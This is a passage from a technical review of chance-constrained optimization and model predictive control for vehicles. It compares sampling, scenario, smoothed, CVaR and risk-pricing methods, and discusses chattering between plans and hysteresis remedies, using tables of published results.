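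More recent tests show the same weakness. In *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied sample average approximation to planning problems, such as filling a knapsack with items of uncertain weight, and checked the resulting plans on a million fresh samples. With 1,000 samples and a 1% risk budget, none of the plans for their 20 largest knapsack problems met the budget. With 10,000 samples and non-Gaussian uncertainty, 65% of the plans for problems of that size still exceeded it.

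Sampling can also create false local optima. Kannan and Luedtke (2018), in *A stochastic approximation method for approximating the efficient frontier*, give an example where a 10,000-sample approximation has several local optima that are nowhere near any local optimum of the true problem. An optimizer that searches only nearby plans may stop at one of them. Smooth approximations of the sampled constraint can reduce both this problem and the variation between draws.

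### The scenario approach

The scenario approach requires the plan to succeed on every sample. If the problem is convex and the plan has n adjustable quantities, Luedtke and Ahmed give the standard sufficient sample size as

N ≥ (2/ε)·ln(1/β) + 2n + (2n/ε)·ln(2/ε)

With that many samples, the chosen plan's true risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − β, whatever the distribution of the disturbances. This probability is over the random draw of the samples, so the plan may exceed the risk budget in at most a fraction β of draws. For ε = 1%, β = 0.1% and n = 10, the formula gives about 12,000 samples.

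The method usually keeps the true risk far below the budget. In a convex problem with a single best plan, at most n of the samples determine that plan, and removing any other sample leaves it unchanged. Suppose the controller draws N + 1 samples and sets one aside at random. The plan found from the other N can fail on that sample only if it is one of the n or fewer that determine the plan for all N + 1, so the average true risk is at most n/(N + 1). With 12,000 samples and n = 10, this bound is 0.08%, about a twelfth of the 1% budget.

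Blackmore and colleagues ran the scenario approach 40 times on the Boeing 747 problem, using 1,439 samples per run for 99.9% confidence. The average true risk was 0.052%, almost 200 times smaller than the 10% budget. The reported spread, apparently a standard deviation, was 0.054 percentage points, so the risk varied a lot relative to its average but stayed far below the budget. The average cost was 2.07, compared with 1.84 for sample average approximation.

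Using fewer samples lowers the cost but weakens the guarantee. Luedtke and Ahmed compared the two methods on a covering problem, in which the planner chooses the cheapest collection of sets that covers a random group of items with at least 95% probability. They solved the problem ten times for each sample size, drawing an independent sample each time, and calculated the true risks exactly.

| Method | Samples | True risk, lowest to highest | Plans within the 5% budget | Cost of those plans |
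|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario approach | 100 | 4.8% to 18.5% | 1 of 10 | 425 |
| Scenario approach | 140 | 1.8% to 8.0% | 8 of 10 | 421 to 429 |
| Sample average approximation | 1,000 | 4.1% to 7.2% | 2 of 10 | 414 |
| Sample average approximation | 10,000 | 4.1% to 5.4% | 8 of 10 | 414 |

With large samples, sample average approximation gave plans with better objective values and more consistent risks, but two of the ten plans still exceeded the risk budget. An intermediate method discards some of the sampled constraints. *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2011) shows that this improves the objective value but weakens the assurance that the plan meets the risk budget.

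The scenario approach has two limits that matter for vehicles. Its standard guarantee requires a convex problem, which excludes most problems with obstacles, and its sample size grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) points out that the optimization becomes intractable for risk budgets between 0.1% and 0.001%, because every sample adds a constraint. At 0.001%, with the same β and n as before, the formula above gives about 26 million samples.

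### Testing against a stricter limit

The usual correction for sampling error is to let the plan fail on at most a share δ of the samples, with δ smaller than the real budget ε. Luedtke and Ahmed show that any one plan with a true risk above ε then passes with probability at most exp(−2N(ε − δ)²). If there are K such plans, the chance that any of them passes is at most K times as large. To keep that chance below β, it is enough to draw

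N ≥ ln(K/β) / (2(ε − δ)²)

samples. This formula is wasteful for small budgets because it ignores the fact that rare events vary less in absolute terms. Chernoff's bound, another standard result, replaces 2(ε − δ)² with

δ·ln(δ/ε) + (1 − δ)·ln((1 − δ)/(1 − ε))

The table compares them for a 1% budget, 1,000 forbidden plans and β = 5%.

| Sample limit δ | Samples by the first formula | Samples by Chernoff's bound |
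|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 5 million | 190,000 |
| 0.5% | 198,000 | 6,400 |

About 990 samples are enough if the controller accepts only plans that fail on none of them, but it then rejects many plans that meet the risk budget.

Luedtke and Ahmed's formula for choosing sample sizes required more samples than they could handle, so they instead tried several values of the risk limit δ and the sample size N and checked each resulting plan afterward. On a transportation problem with a 5% risk budget, setting δ at or near 5% produced no plans that met the budget, even with large samples, so they used limits between 3% and 3.6%.

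Dumouchelle and colleagues generate 1,000 candidate plans and then test them on a million samples not used in the search. Because only 1,000 plans need checking, lowering the failure rate permitted on the samples by 0.22 percentage points is enough for 95% confidence that the chosen plan meets the budget. With a 1% budget, a plan may fail on at most 0.78% of the samples. Every plan chosen this way met its budget in their tests, and the average loss in objective value was at most 0.64% in any setting. Two methods that build caution into the optimization lost between 0.9% and 10.4%. The margin stays at 0.22 points when the budget is smaller, so a budget of 0.1% would need more samples or a tighter bound.

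A stricter limit prevents many dangerous errors, but it does not make the controller's decisions steadier. Suppose the controller again uses 1,000 runs and a 1% budget but accepts at most 5 failures instead of 10. The chance of accepting a plan with a true risk of 1.1% falls from 46% to 4%, but the chance of accepting the permitted 0.9% plan also falls, from 71% to 11%. The unstable range moves from plans near 1% to plans near 0.5%. A plan with a true risk of 0.5%, which almost always passed before, now fails 38% of the time, and two tests of it disagree 47% of the time.

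### Distributionally robust constraints

A distributionally robust chance constraint requires the probability of failure to stay within the budget for every distribution in a chosen set, called the ambiguity set. This protects against both modeling and sampling errors if the set contains the true distribution.

Suppose the set contains every distribution that differs from the estimated one by at most 0.2 percentage points in the probability of any event. A plan's worst-case risk is then its estimated risk plus 0.2 points. With a 1% budget, the robust constraint is therefore equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint with a 0.8% limit. Kannan and Luedtke note a similar link for a family of robust problems, where the curve of the lowest objective value at each risk level can be obtained from the same curve for the ordinary problem.

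Other ambiguity sets change the margin much more. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation of the position error, then by Cantelli's inequality an error of k or more standard deviations toward the wall has a probability of at most 1/(1 + k²). A 1% risk budget then requires a margin of 9.95 standard deviations instead of 2.33. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the vehicle must stay 4.97 m from the wall instead of 1.16 m.

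Neither constraint removes the cutoff. In the Cantelli case, the required margin is still a fixed multiple of the estimated standard deviation, so a 10% change in that estimate changes the margin by 10%, which is now 0.50 m instead of 0.12 m. A plan close to the new cutoff can flip just as easily as a plan close to the old one. However, plans on both sides of the new cutoff are usually well within the real budget, so a flip is less likely to endanger the vehicle. The larger margin also makes some tasks impossible. In a corridor 4 m wide, for example, no path would be far enough from both walls.

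## Smoothing the constraint and pricing risk

"Smoothing" can mean three changes to a chance-constrained controller, each of which addresses a different instability. Replacing the count of failed samples with a smooth curve reduces the jitter that counting causes. Limiting the average of the worst outcomes can make the feasible set convex, which prevents jumps between separate groups of plans. Replacing the limit on risk with a penalty in the objective keeps the objective value from jumping, although the plan can still change abruptly.

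### A smooth count of failures

Let z measure how far an outcome lies beyond the safety boundary, so failure means z > 0. For a vehicle near a wall, z is the distance past the wall and is negative when the vehicle stays clear.

When a controller estimates risk by counting each sample as 0 if it is safe and 1 if it fails, moving the path by a millimeter usually leaves the estimate unchanged. The estimate jumps only when a sample crosses the boundary between safe and failed. Most solvers for nonlinear problems choose their next step from the gradient, the rate at which the constraint changes with the plan, but the gradient of this estimate is zero almost everywhere.

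The usual repair is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z/τ))

The width τ has the same units as z. If τ is 0.1 m, a sample that ends exactly at the wall counts as half a failure, one that stops 0.1 m short counts as 0.27, and one that stops 0.5 m short counts as 0.007. Every sample near the wall now contributes to the gradient.

The curve also changes the estimated risk. For example, a vehicle with a position error of 0.5 m (one standard deviation) that passes 1.16 m from a wall has a true risk of 1%. The smoothed risk is about 1.4% with τ = 0.1 m and 1.02% with τ = 0.02 m. It is too high here because near misses are more common than slight collisions. *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation* (Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter, 2019) proves that a similar symmetric curve overstates the risk whenever the probability density of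 z falls steadily across the smoothed band.

As τ shrinks, the sigmoid approaches the original step from 0 to 1 at every point except z = 0, but the problem becomes harder to solve. Kannan and Luedtke calculate that the slope can reach 0.25/τ and bound the curvature by 0.1/τ². Halving τ doubles the steepest slope and quadruples the bound on the curvature. They first solve the problem with a large τ, then solve it twice more, dividing τ by 10 each time and starting from the previous solution.

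A narrow curve also brings back the sampling noise. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues found that as the curve narrowed, plans became less cautious and varied more between samples. To choose the width, they solve the problem, test the plan on a large new sample, then narrow the curve if the plan is too safe or widen it if the plan is too risky.

A smooth probability can still have gradients too small to be useful, because a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly changes with the plan. In one small test, Peña-Ordieres and colleagues gave a standard solver an exact, smooth formula for the probability. The solver took 6 to 36 iterations when they bounded the search range and failed when they did not. When they instead limited the corresponding quantile of z, which is a distance rather than a probability, the solver took 6 iterations every time.

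The plain sigmoid counts a slight failure as little more than half a failure, so it can understate the risk. Cao and Zavala (2020), in *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs*, use a curve that is never below the step:

max(0, 2(1 + μ)/(μ + exp(−z/τ)) − 1)

Raising μ and narrowing τ together brings the curve closer to the step. Apart from sampling error, any plan that meets the smoothed constraint also meets the real one.

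A difference-of-convex approximation uses a straight ramp of width w:

(1/w)·(max(0, z + w) − max(0, z))

The ramp rises from 0 at z = −w to 1 at z = 0 and stays there. Both terms are convex, so if z is convex in the plan, an optimizer can replace the subtracted term with a tangent, solve the resulting convex problem, and repeat. Cui and colleagues extend the approach to constraints in which z is nonconvex and has kinks. They prove convergence only to stationary points, which are plans that no small change improves to first order but that may be far from the best plan.

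### What the convergence results cover

Cao and Zavala prove that as their curve sharpens, the smoothed problem's best objective value approaches that of the original problem, and any limit of the smoothed problem's best plans is a best plan for the original. The theorem requires that the set of plans is bounded, that the distribution of z puts no positive probability on the boundary, and that every permitted plan is a limit of plans whose risk is strictly below the budget.

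The two-route problem violates this last condition when the budget is exactly 1.5%. Route B is permitted at that budget, but any curve that even slightly overstates the route's risk excludes it. The smoothed problem therefore has a best cost of 20 at every width, while the true best cost is 10.

Peña-Ordieres and colleagues let the number of samples grow while the width shrinks. They prove convergence if z has a continuous distribution and plans strictly within the budget come arbitrarily close to some best plan. Kannan and Luedtke prove a similar result for the reverse problem, in which the controller minimizes risk under a cap on cost. All three theorems assume that the solver finds the best plan overall, which it often cannot for nonconvex problems. Kannan and Luedtke's result for stationary points assumes that the distribution function is continuously differentiable near the boundary,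 which they call quite a strong assumption.

van Ackooij, Pérez-Aros and colleagues (2023), in *Inner Moreau envelope of nonsmooth conic chance constrained optimization problems*, smooth the constraint function inside the probability and leave the count alone. This helps when z is the largest of several quantities and so has kinks. They too prove that the smoothed solutions converge, and they describe the same trade-off between precision and ease of computation.

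None of these results rules out jumps in the best plan. In the earlier example of a short route through a gap, a sigmoid 0.1 m wide makes the controller stop using the gap at a width of about 2.75 m instead of 2.58 m. The plan and the objective value jump in both cases because the permitted paths through the gap disappear, even when the constraint changes smoothly.

Peña-Ordieres and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a problem that seems to have two real local minima, near x = 1.8 and x = −0.8. They used 1,000 samples and ten starting points. With a width of 0.1, three of the ten searches ended at false minima created by the sampling. A width of 1 gave a less noisy boundary and reduced the average number of iterations from 11.6 to 8.2. But the two real minima remain at either width, and a small change in the problem could change which one is better.

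Smoothing can make the risk of the chosen plan more consistent from one sample to the next. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues tested this on a knapsack problem with 20 divisible items and 10 weight limits, all of which had to hold with 95% probability. In ten runs with 100 samples each, the smoothed method gave plans with success probabilities between 95.0% and 95.2%. Exact counting, which required a mixed-integer solver with a time limit, gave probabilities between 94.5% and 97.2%. With 1,000 samples, the smoothed method had the wider range, 95.0% to 95.9%, compared with 95.0% to 95.4% for exact counting. Both methods also had a parameter tuned by checking plans on new samples, so the results do not isolate the effect of smoothing.

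### Conditional value at risk

Removing the subtracted term from the ramp leaves max(0, 1 + z/w), which is convex but keeps rising after z passes 0. Cao and Zavala note that no convex function of this kind fits the step more closely from above. Choosing the best w for each plan turns this function into a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR).

For a risk budget ε, CVaR is the average of z over the worst ε share of outcomes. With a 1% budget and 10,000 equally likely outcomes, it is the average of the 100 largest values of z. The general formula is

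CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(0, z − t)]/ε }

where E denotes the expected value. The controller requires CVaR ≤ 0.

Requiring a CVaR of zero or less is at least as strict as the chance constraint. If more than an ε share of outcomes were failures, every outcome in the worst ε share would have a positive z, so their average, the CVaR, would also be positive. A plan can meet the chance constraint but fail the CVaR requirement. Suppose ε is 1% and a plan ends 2 m past a wall in 0.5% of runs and stays 1 m clear in the rest. Its failure probability is half the limit, but its CVaR is (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1)/1 = 0.5 m, so the controller rejects it.

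The feasible set is convex if z is convex in the plan for every disturbance, meaning that the z of a blend of two plans is never above the same blend of their z values. Subtracting t, replacing negative values with zero and averaging all preserve convexity, so the expression in braces is convex in the plan and t together. Minimizing over t then gives a convex function of the plan. The protection against jumps in convex problems therefore applies if the cost is strictly convex and some plan has a CVaR below zero.

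The next table compares the margins these methods require from a straight wall, given a 1% budget and Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. It includes the Bernstein approximation, which uses an exponential curve. Cao and Zavala describe this approximation as stricter than CVaR.

| Constraint | Margin in standard deviations | Margin | True risk at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chance constraint | 2.33 | 1.16 m | 1% |
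| Sigmoid, τ = 0.1 m | 2.48 | 1.24 m | 0.66% |
| CVaR | 2.67 | 1.33 m | 0.38% |
| Bernstein | 3.03 | 1.52 m | 0.12% |

CVaR adds more caution when errors have heavy tails, because it depends on the size of the worst failures. If the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the exact constraint requires 1.31 m and CVaR 2.02 m.

A convex constraint can also rule out every plan. In the corridor with sideways gusts, a 1.5% budget permits a path on either side but not one in the middle. A convex substitute that treats the two sides alike cannot permit both side paths without also permitting the middle one. CVaR rejects all three paths, which prevents jumps between the sides but leaves the controller without a plan.

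Several recent controllers use CVaR. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) adopts it because the chance constraint is nonconvex and hard to compute. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) combines it with protection against errors in the assumed distribution. *DiffCVaR* (2026) applies it to a robot among moving obstacles, where the distribution of each obstacle's predicted motion can have several peaks.

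CVaR is hard to apply to obstacles because the depth by which a vehicle enters one is not convex in the vehicle's path. The depth is negative on both sides of the obstacle and positive in between. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026), which describes a controller for autonomous driving, replaces the obstacle constraints with straight-line ones before applying CVaR. This makes the problem convex, but each line commits the vehicle to one side of the obstacle, so the plan can still jump if the controller draws the line on the other side in the next cycle.

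### Tests of CVaR and a sigmoid

Cao and Zavala compared CVaR with their own sigmoid on three design problems. In one, a farmer divides land among three crops and must earn at least $50,000 with 95% probability, although the beet yield is uncertain. In another, an engineer chooses the height and diameter of a gas flare so that radiation at the ground exceeds a limit with at most 5% probability. The third problem is to set a wind turbine's controls so that the peak load exceeds a threshold with at most 50% probability. They used 1,000, 2,000 and 230 scenarios, respectively. They started each run from the CVaR solution and then sharpened the sigmoid in steps.

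| Problem | Risk budget | Result with CVaR | Risk with CVaR | Result with sigmoid | Risk with sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, expected profit | 5% | $76,455 | 2.2% | $85,472 | 4.7% |
| Flare, cost | 5% | $121,170 | 2.1% | $109,488 | 4.9% |
| Turbine, expected power | 50% | 3.55 MW | 25.2% | 3.87 MW | 41.7% |

The sigmoid gave a better objective value than CVaR in all three problems by using more of the risk budget. In the farm problem, where an exact solution was available, the best expected profit was $86,431. CVaR fell 11.5% short of that and the sigmoid 1.1%. The sigmoid's improvement on the turbine problem depended on the loose risk budget. With a 5% budget, CVaR did no better than requiring every scenario to succeed, and the sigmoid could not improve on CVaR's result. The sigmoid was also slow. CVaR took 0.8 hours on the turbine problem, and refining its solution with the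 sigmoid took another 5.4 hours.

These risks appear to come from the same scenarios that produced the plans, so the true risks may be higher. Kannan and Luedtke tested Cao and Zavala's method on a portfolio of 1,000 stocks with a 1% risk budget, where they could calculate the true risk exactly. With 1,000 scenarios, the true risk was between 10.6% and 13%, depending on the settings. The optimizer had 1,000 quantities to adjust, so it could probably fit chance patterns in the sample. With 10,000 scenarios, one setting gave a risk far below one in a billion and the other two ran out of time. Kannan and Luedtke's own method draws new samples at every step and came very close to the exact trade-off between return and risk.

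### A price on risk

Neither test included a price on risk, but the two-route problem shows how a price changes the controller's behavior. The controller has no budget and minimizes

cost + λ·risk

where λ is the price of one percentage point of risk. Ono and colleagues use such a price to search for plans to mix. Here the controller simply takes the plan with the lowest total.

With λ = 10, route A's total is 20 + 10 × 0.5 = 25. Route B has a cost of 10, so its total is also 25 when its risk is 1.5%. The table varies the risk of route B and compares this controller with one that has a 1% budget.

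| Risk of route B | Choice with a 1% budget | Its cost | Choice with a price of 10 | Its total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99% | B | 10 | B | 19.9 |
| 1.01% | A | 20 | B | 20.1 |
| 1.49% | A | 20 | B | 24.9 |
| 1.51% | A | 20 | A | 25 |

Under the budget, a 0.02 percentage point change in risk at the cutoff changes the cost by 10. Under the price, the vehicle still switches to a completely different road when route B's risk passes 1.5%, but the two routes have equal totals at that point. If the true risk is 1.51% and the controller estimates it as 1.49%, it takes route B at a total of 25.1 instead of the other route at 25.

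The same reasoning applies to any number of plans. If every estimated risk is within δ percentage points of the true one, every estimated total is within λδ of the true total. The chosen plan's true total is then at most 2λδ above the best. With λ = 10 and errors of up to 0.1 points, the loss is at most 2. A hard cutoff has no such bound, since an arbitrarily small error can cause a loss equal to the full difference between two plans.

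Only the total is stable. When the chosen route flips, its cost still changes by 10 and its risk by one percentage point, and these changes cancel only because the designer assigned them equal value. The total also leaves out any cost of switching routes partway.

### The case for a budget

Pricing risk does not limit it. Suppose a storm raises the risk of route A to 5% and that of route B to 5.5%. With λ = 10, the totals are 70 and 65, so the controller takes route B at 5.5%. It compares the routes only with each other, so it still picks one when both become much more dangerous. A 1% budget would forbid both. The priced controller would stay at home only if the designer had also given it that option, with a cost for not making the trip.

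A large enough saving can also outweigh any amount of risk. At the same price, a plan that saves 30 units of cost may carry up to three more percentage points of risk. That trade-off may be reasonable for a cargo drone whose owner bears the loss, but it is hard to defend when the operator keeps the savings and people below bear the risk.

The designer has to justify the price. At 10 units per percentage point, a failure that is certain to happen counts as 1,000 units, or 50 trips on route A. If a failure destroys only the vehicle, the designer can start from the cost of replacing it. If it can kill someone, the designer has to put a value on a life, and people disagree about that value. With a budget, the designer doesn't have to state the figure, but the budget still implies a trade-off. On Ono and colleagues' grid, the two routes have equal totals at a price of about 20 units of path length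 per percentage point. At any lower price, the controller would take the shorter route, which the 2% budget rules out.

There may also be no price that reproduces a given budget. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) moves the safety requirement into the cost so that dynamic programming, which works backward from the final step, can solve nonconvex problems. It notes that a duality gap may remain if the controller cannot randomize. The best plan within the budget may then not have the lowest total at any price, as with the hypothetical 115-unit route on the grid.

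Kannan and Luedtke suggest computing the lowest achievable risk at many levels of cost before choosing a risk budget. In the two-route problem, the curve would show the drop in cost at 1.5%, and the designer could set the budget away from that point or accept the extra risk. This works best for a decision made once in advance, because the curve changes whenever a moving vehicle measures its state again.

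## Switching back and forth between plans

A moving vehicle replans many times on one trip, so it can jump between the same two plans repeatedly. The result can be chattering, or rapid switching. A single plan jump needs only one small change in an input. Chattering also requires that the controller replans repeatedly, that an input such as the measured position or the estimated risk keeps varying, and that the two plans remain almost equally good.

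With a risk budget, two plans can be close in this sense even if their costs are far apart. Suppose the budget is 1%, route B has a true risk of 0.9%, and the controller tests it on 1,000 fresh simulated runs ten times a second. Two such tests disagree 41% of the time, so the controller changes route about four times a second. If route B's true risk were 0.5%, it would change route only about once every four seconds. A controller that planned only once would not switch. The switching also ends once the vehicle is so far past the fork that taking the other route would mean turning back.

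Rapid switching can be useful if it has few drawbacks. Makarow and Kirches (2024) show in *Fast Switching in Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control* that a machine whose controls have only a few settings can imitate an intermediate setting as closely as desired by switching between them fast enough. For example, a valve that can only be open or shut delivers about half its full flow if it is open half the time. The same averaging is dangerous when steering around an obstacle, because switching rapidly between left and right averages out to heading straight toward it.

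### How small disturbances can stop progress

To prove that a model predictive controller reaches its target, engineers usually show that the value function, which is the cost of the best plan, falls at every step. If the best plan costs 10 and its first step costs 1, the remaining steps cost 9. The controller can still follow those steps next, so the best cost is then at most 9. The argument assumes that nothing disturbs the system.

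*Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) showed that a controller can be stable by this kind of proof and still fail under arbitrarily small disturbances. An earlier conference paper by the same group, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), gives examples with hard state constraints, or with a required end state and a short horizon. In these examples, tiny disturbances can keep the system far from its target forever, even though a permitted plan exists at every step. This failure does not happen in linear systems with convex constraints. It can happen only if the value function and the control law are both discontinuous somewhere inside the region where permitted plans exist.

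A small disturbance can undo a vehicle's progress if the value function is discontinuous. Suppose each step lowers the cost by 1 and a disturbance then shifts the vehicle by 1 cm. If the value function changes by at most 0.2 per centimeter, the cost falls from 10 to at most 9.2, so the vehicle still makes progress. But if the shift carries the vehicle across a jump of 10 in the value function, the cost rises from 10 to 19. A 1 mm shift would raise the cost by the same amount if the vehicle were close enough to the jump. The vehicle permanently stops making progress only if disturbances keep pushing it back across the jump.

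*Beyond inherent robustness* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2024) credits Grimm and colleagues with proving that a continuous value function guarantees some robustness. Earlier researchers had proved the same for a continuous control law. Both guarantees cover only disturbances below some size, which may be very small. A chance-constrained controller can lack even this protection, because its value function may jump where a plan's risk crosses the budget.

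### Discontinuous controllers that tolerate disturbances

A jump in the value function does not always make a controller fragile. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, give an example with a single state x and a control u between 0 and 1. The next state is

x·(5u + 1/(1 + (x − 1)²))

and the controller must bring x to within 0.5 of zero in two steps while using as little control as it can. From x = 0.65 it can simply leave the control at zero, and x falls to 0.58 and then to 0.49. From x = 0.66 the same plan ends at 0.507, just outside the target region. The only way to reach the target in two steps is to push x out to about 3.41, from which it falls back to 0.5 without any control. This small change in the starting state raises the best control from 0 to about 0.86 and the cost from about 3 to about 23.

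The system still tolerates small disturbances because the old plan remains usable. Suppose the push takes x only to 3.40. One step without control leads to 0.503, which misses the target region, but a second step leads to 0.40. The controller has two steps each time it replans, so it still has a permitted plan.

The general proof uses the fact that the cost of a fixed plan changes continuously with the state, even where the cost of the best plan jumps. At the next step, therefore,

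best cost ≤ cost of the old plan ≤ previous best cost − progress + effect of the disturbance

as long as the old plan is still permitted. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, gives a short version of this argument and points out that neither the value function nor the control law has to be continuous.

Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, extend the result to a harder case. Their system has two states, and a control u adds u to the first and u³ to the second. The controller must bring both to zero in exactly three steps. If the states are 1 and 1/9, three control moves of −1/3 do this at a cost of about 0.9, excluding the fixed cost of the starting state. If the second state is slightly below 1/9, no plan close to that one works, and the cost is at least about 2.7. The value function jumps along a curve that reaches the target. However,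 the first control move always takes the system to a region that the curve does not enter. The gap between this region and the curve widens with distance from the target, so a small disturbance can push the system across the curve only near the target, where the jump is small.

These results offer limited reassurance about risk budgets because they require the old plan to stay permitted after a disturbance. Allan and colleagues replace hard limits on the state with penalties because a disturbance can push a planned path into an obstacle. Kuntz and Rawlings leave out state constraints because an ordinary model predictive controller cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting them. A hard risk budget has the same problem, since a single gust toward a wall can push an unchanged plan over the budget, and the controller can then no longer fall back on it.

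### Held at the dividing line

The systems that Allan and colleagues studied move well away from the discontinuity in one step. A vehicle that replans very often moves only a short distance between measurements, so it can stay near the point where its best plan changes. In *Hybrid MPC* (2007), Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues prove that small measurement errors can then keep it there, whatever the controller's objective, if the controller chooses its move from the current measurement alone.

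Suppose the vehicle has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right and can move at most a distance d per step. A dividing line separates the positions from which the controller goes left from those where it goes right. The proof runs as follows:

1. The vehicle is on the left side, less than d from the line, so some point z on the right side is less than d away from it.
2. A measurement error makes the vehicle appear to be at z, and the controller makes the move that it would make from z.
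3. If this takes the vehicle to the right side, it has crossed the line during a move of at most d and is still within d of the line.
4. If the vehicle is still on the left, compare its position with the point that the same move would have reached from z. That point is on the right, because a vehicle that starts on the right and has no measurement errors keeps going right. It is also less than d from the vehicle, so the line runs between them and the vehicle is again within d of it.

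The same reasoning applies at every later step and on the other side. Errors smaller than d can therefore keep the vehicle near the line until it hits the obstacle, or keep it on the wrong side of the obstacle indefinitely. At 2 m/s, d is 10 cm with 20 cycles per second and 1 cm with 200, so faster replanning makes the vehicle vulnerable to smaller errors.

A vehicle heading for a single point in open space does not switch back and forth between plans. Measurement errors leave it off target by a distance proportional to their size, however often it measures.

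The proof assumes the worst possible sequence of errors. Random errors are unlikely to hold a vehicle at the line forever, but they can delay its choice long enough to cause a crash.

### Keeping the earlier plan

One simple remedy is to carry out several steps of a plan before measuring again, which lets the vehicle get clear of the dividing line. But the vehicle then reacts slowly if something really changes. Tuna and colleagues prefer to measure at every step and give the controller a memory of its earlier decision.

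In their version with memory, the controller stores the next M moves of its current plan. At each step it computes the cost W of the best plan that begins with those moves and the cost V of the best plan overall. It keeps the stored moves if

W ≤ μ·V

where μ is a fixed factor greater than 1, and otherwise switches to the new plan. With μ = 1.4 and a new plan that costs 10, the controller keeps the old one as long as it costs no more than 14.

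A version with logic stores only the current choice, such as "pass on the left". It computes the lowest cost for each choice and switches only if the current choice's cost is more than μ times the lowest overall. Both versions are forms of hysteresis, a rule that keeps the current choice until an alternative is better by a set margin. Hysteresis widens the dividing line between choices into a band, and a vehicle inside the band keeps its current choice.

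Tuna and colleagues tested the version with memory against an obstacle that moved sideways to block the vehicle, always one step late. Without memory, the vehicle set off to pass on one side. The obstacle followed, which made the other side shorter, so the vehicle turned back, and it never reached its target. With five stored moves and μ = 1.4, the vehicle kept to its original side and got past the obstacle.

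### The obstacle simulation

To measure the effect of random errors, Tuna and colleagues simulated a vehicle that moves forward at a constant speed of 1 and left or right at the same speed. An obstacle 1 unit wide lies 1.5 units ahead. The vehicle starts at a random sideways position near the obstacle's center line, and each measurement of its sideways position has a random error of up to 0.8 units either way. Without these errors, the vehicle would have three times as long as it needs to get clear.

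These runs used the logic version with a cost that grows exponentially with the sideways position, so the hysteresis band has width ln μ. The table gives the number of crashes in 50,000 runs at each setting, followed by the average number of switches per run.

| Band width | μ | Time step 0.1 | Time step 0.01 | Time step 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no hysteresis) | 1 | 5,110 crashes, 2.61 switches | 5,927 crashes, 26.1 switches | 6,125 crashes, 263 switches |
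| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1,575 crashes, 1.13 switches | 2,549 crashes, 10.0 switches | 2,638 crashes, 101 switches |
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 47 crashes, 0.46 switches | 241 crashes, 2.05 switches | 298 crashes, 17.7 switches |
| 1.25 | 3.49 | 1 crash, 0.34 switches | 6 crashes, 0.73 switches | 17 crashes, 3.92 switches |
| 1.5 | 4.48 | 0 crashes, 0.25 switches | 0 crashes, 0.42 switches | 0 crashes, 0.54 switches |

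Without hysteresis, replanning 100 times as often produced about 100 times as many switches but only a fifth more crashes. The crashes level off because, with very short steps, the left and right moves average out to an outward drift. When the vehicle's true position is y units right of center, the measurement puts it on the right with probability (y + 0.8)/1.6, so it drifts outward at a speed of y/0.8. Over the 1.5 time units available, this multiplies its distance from the center line by about 6.5. A vehicle that starts 0.1 units off center ends up 0.65 units away and clears the obstacle, while one that starts at 0.05 units gets only 0.33 units away and crashes.

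Hysteresis prevents these crashes by making most of the errors too small to change the vehicle's direction. Tuna and colleagues prove that errors of up to half the band width cannot cause a crash in this system, however short the time step, if the vehicle starts far enough away. The widest band in the table guarantees safety for errors up to 0.75, slightly below the 0.8 in the simulation, but no run with that band crashed. Guaranteeing safety for errors of 0.8 would require a band 1.6 units wide, or a μ of about 5.

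A wider band also means the vehicle must start farther from the obstacle. The guarantee requires a distance of at least (1 + s)/2 units, where s is the band width, because the vehicle may have to cross half the band and then half the obstacle. With s = 1.5 this distance is 1.25 units. If s were more than 2, the 1.5 units in the simulation would not be enough.

Tuna and colleagues warn that, outside this simple setting, too wide a band can make a controller "obstinate rather than decisive". With μ = 3, for instance, a robot whose usual doorway has just closed would keep to a detour with a cost of 25 even when a route through another doorway has a cost of 10. They also warn that a larger μ can delay arrival at the target, and that in the memory version, raising μ or storing more moves does not always make the system more robust. They give no general rule for choosing μ or the number of moves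 to store.

### Hysteresis with a risk budget

The simulation has measurement errors but no probability budget, so its crash counts do not indicate how often a chance-constrained controller would crash. The dividing-line argument still applies to a chance-constrained controller that decides from its current measurement alone and moves only a short distance per step. For such a controller, the line consists of the states where the best permitted plan changes, including states where a plan's estimated risk equals the budget. Errors in the estimated risk can have the same effect as errors in the measured position.

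This remedy is harder to apply to a controller with a hard risk budget. The factor μ compares costs, but the controller cannot keep a plan whose estimated risk is over budget, however low its cost. Hysteresis therefore has to apply to the risk as well. A controller could adopt a plan only if its estimated risk is well below the budget, then keep it until the estimate exceeds the budget. The next table shows the effect on route B, which has a true risk of 0.9%, with a budget of 1% and fresh simulated runs in every cycle.

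| Simulated runs | Adopt route B at or below | Drop it above | Cycles with a switch | Cycles on route B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 41% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 16% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 23% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 1% | 3% | 11% |

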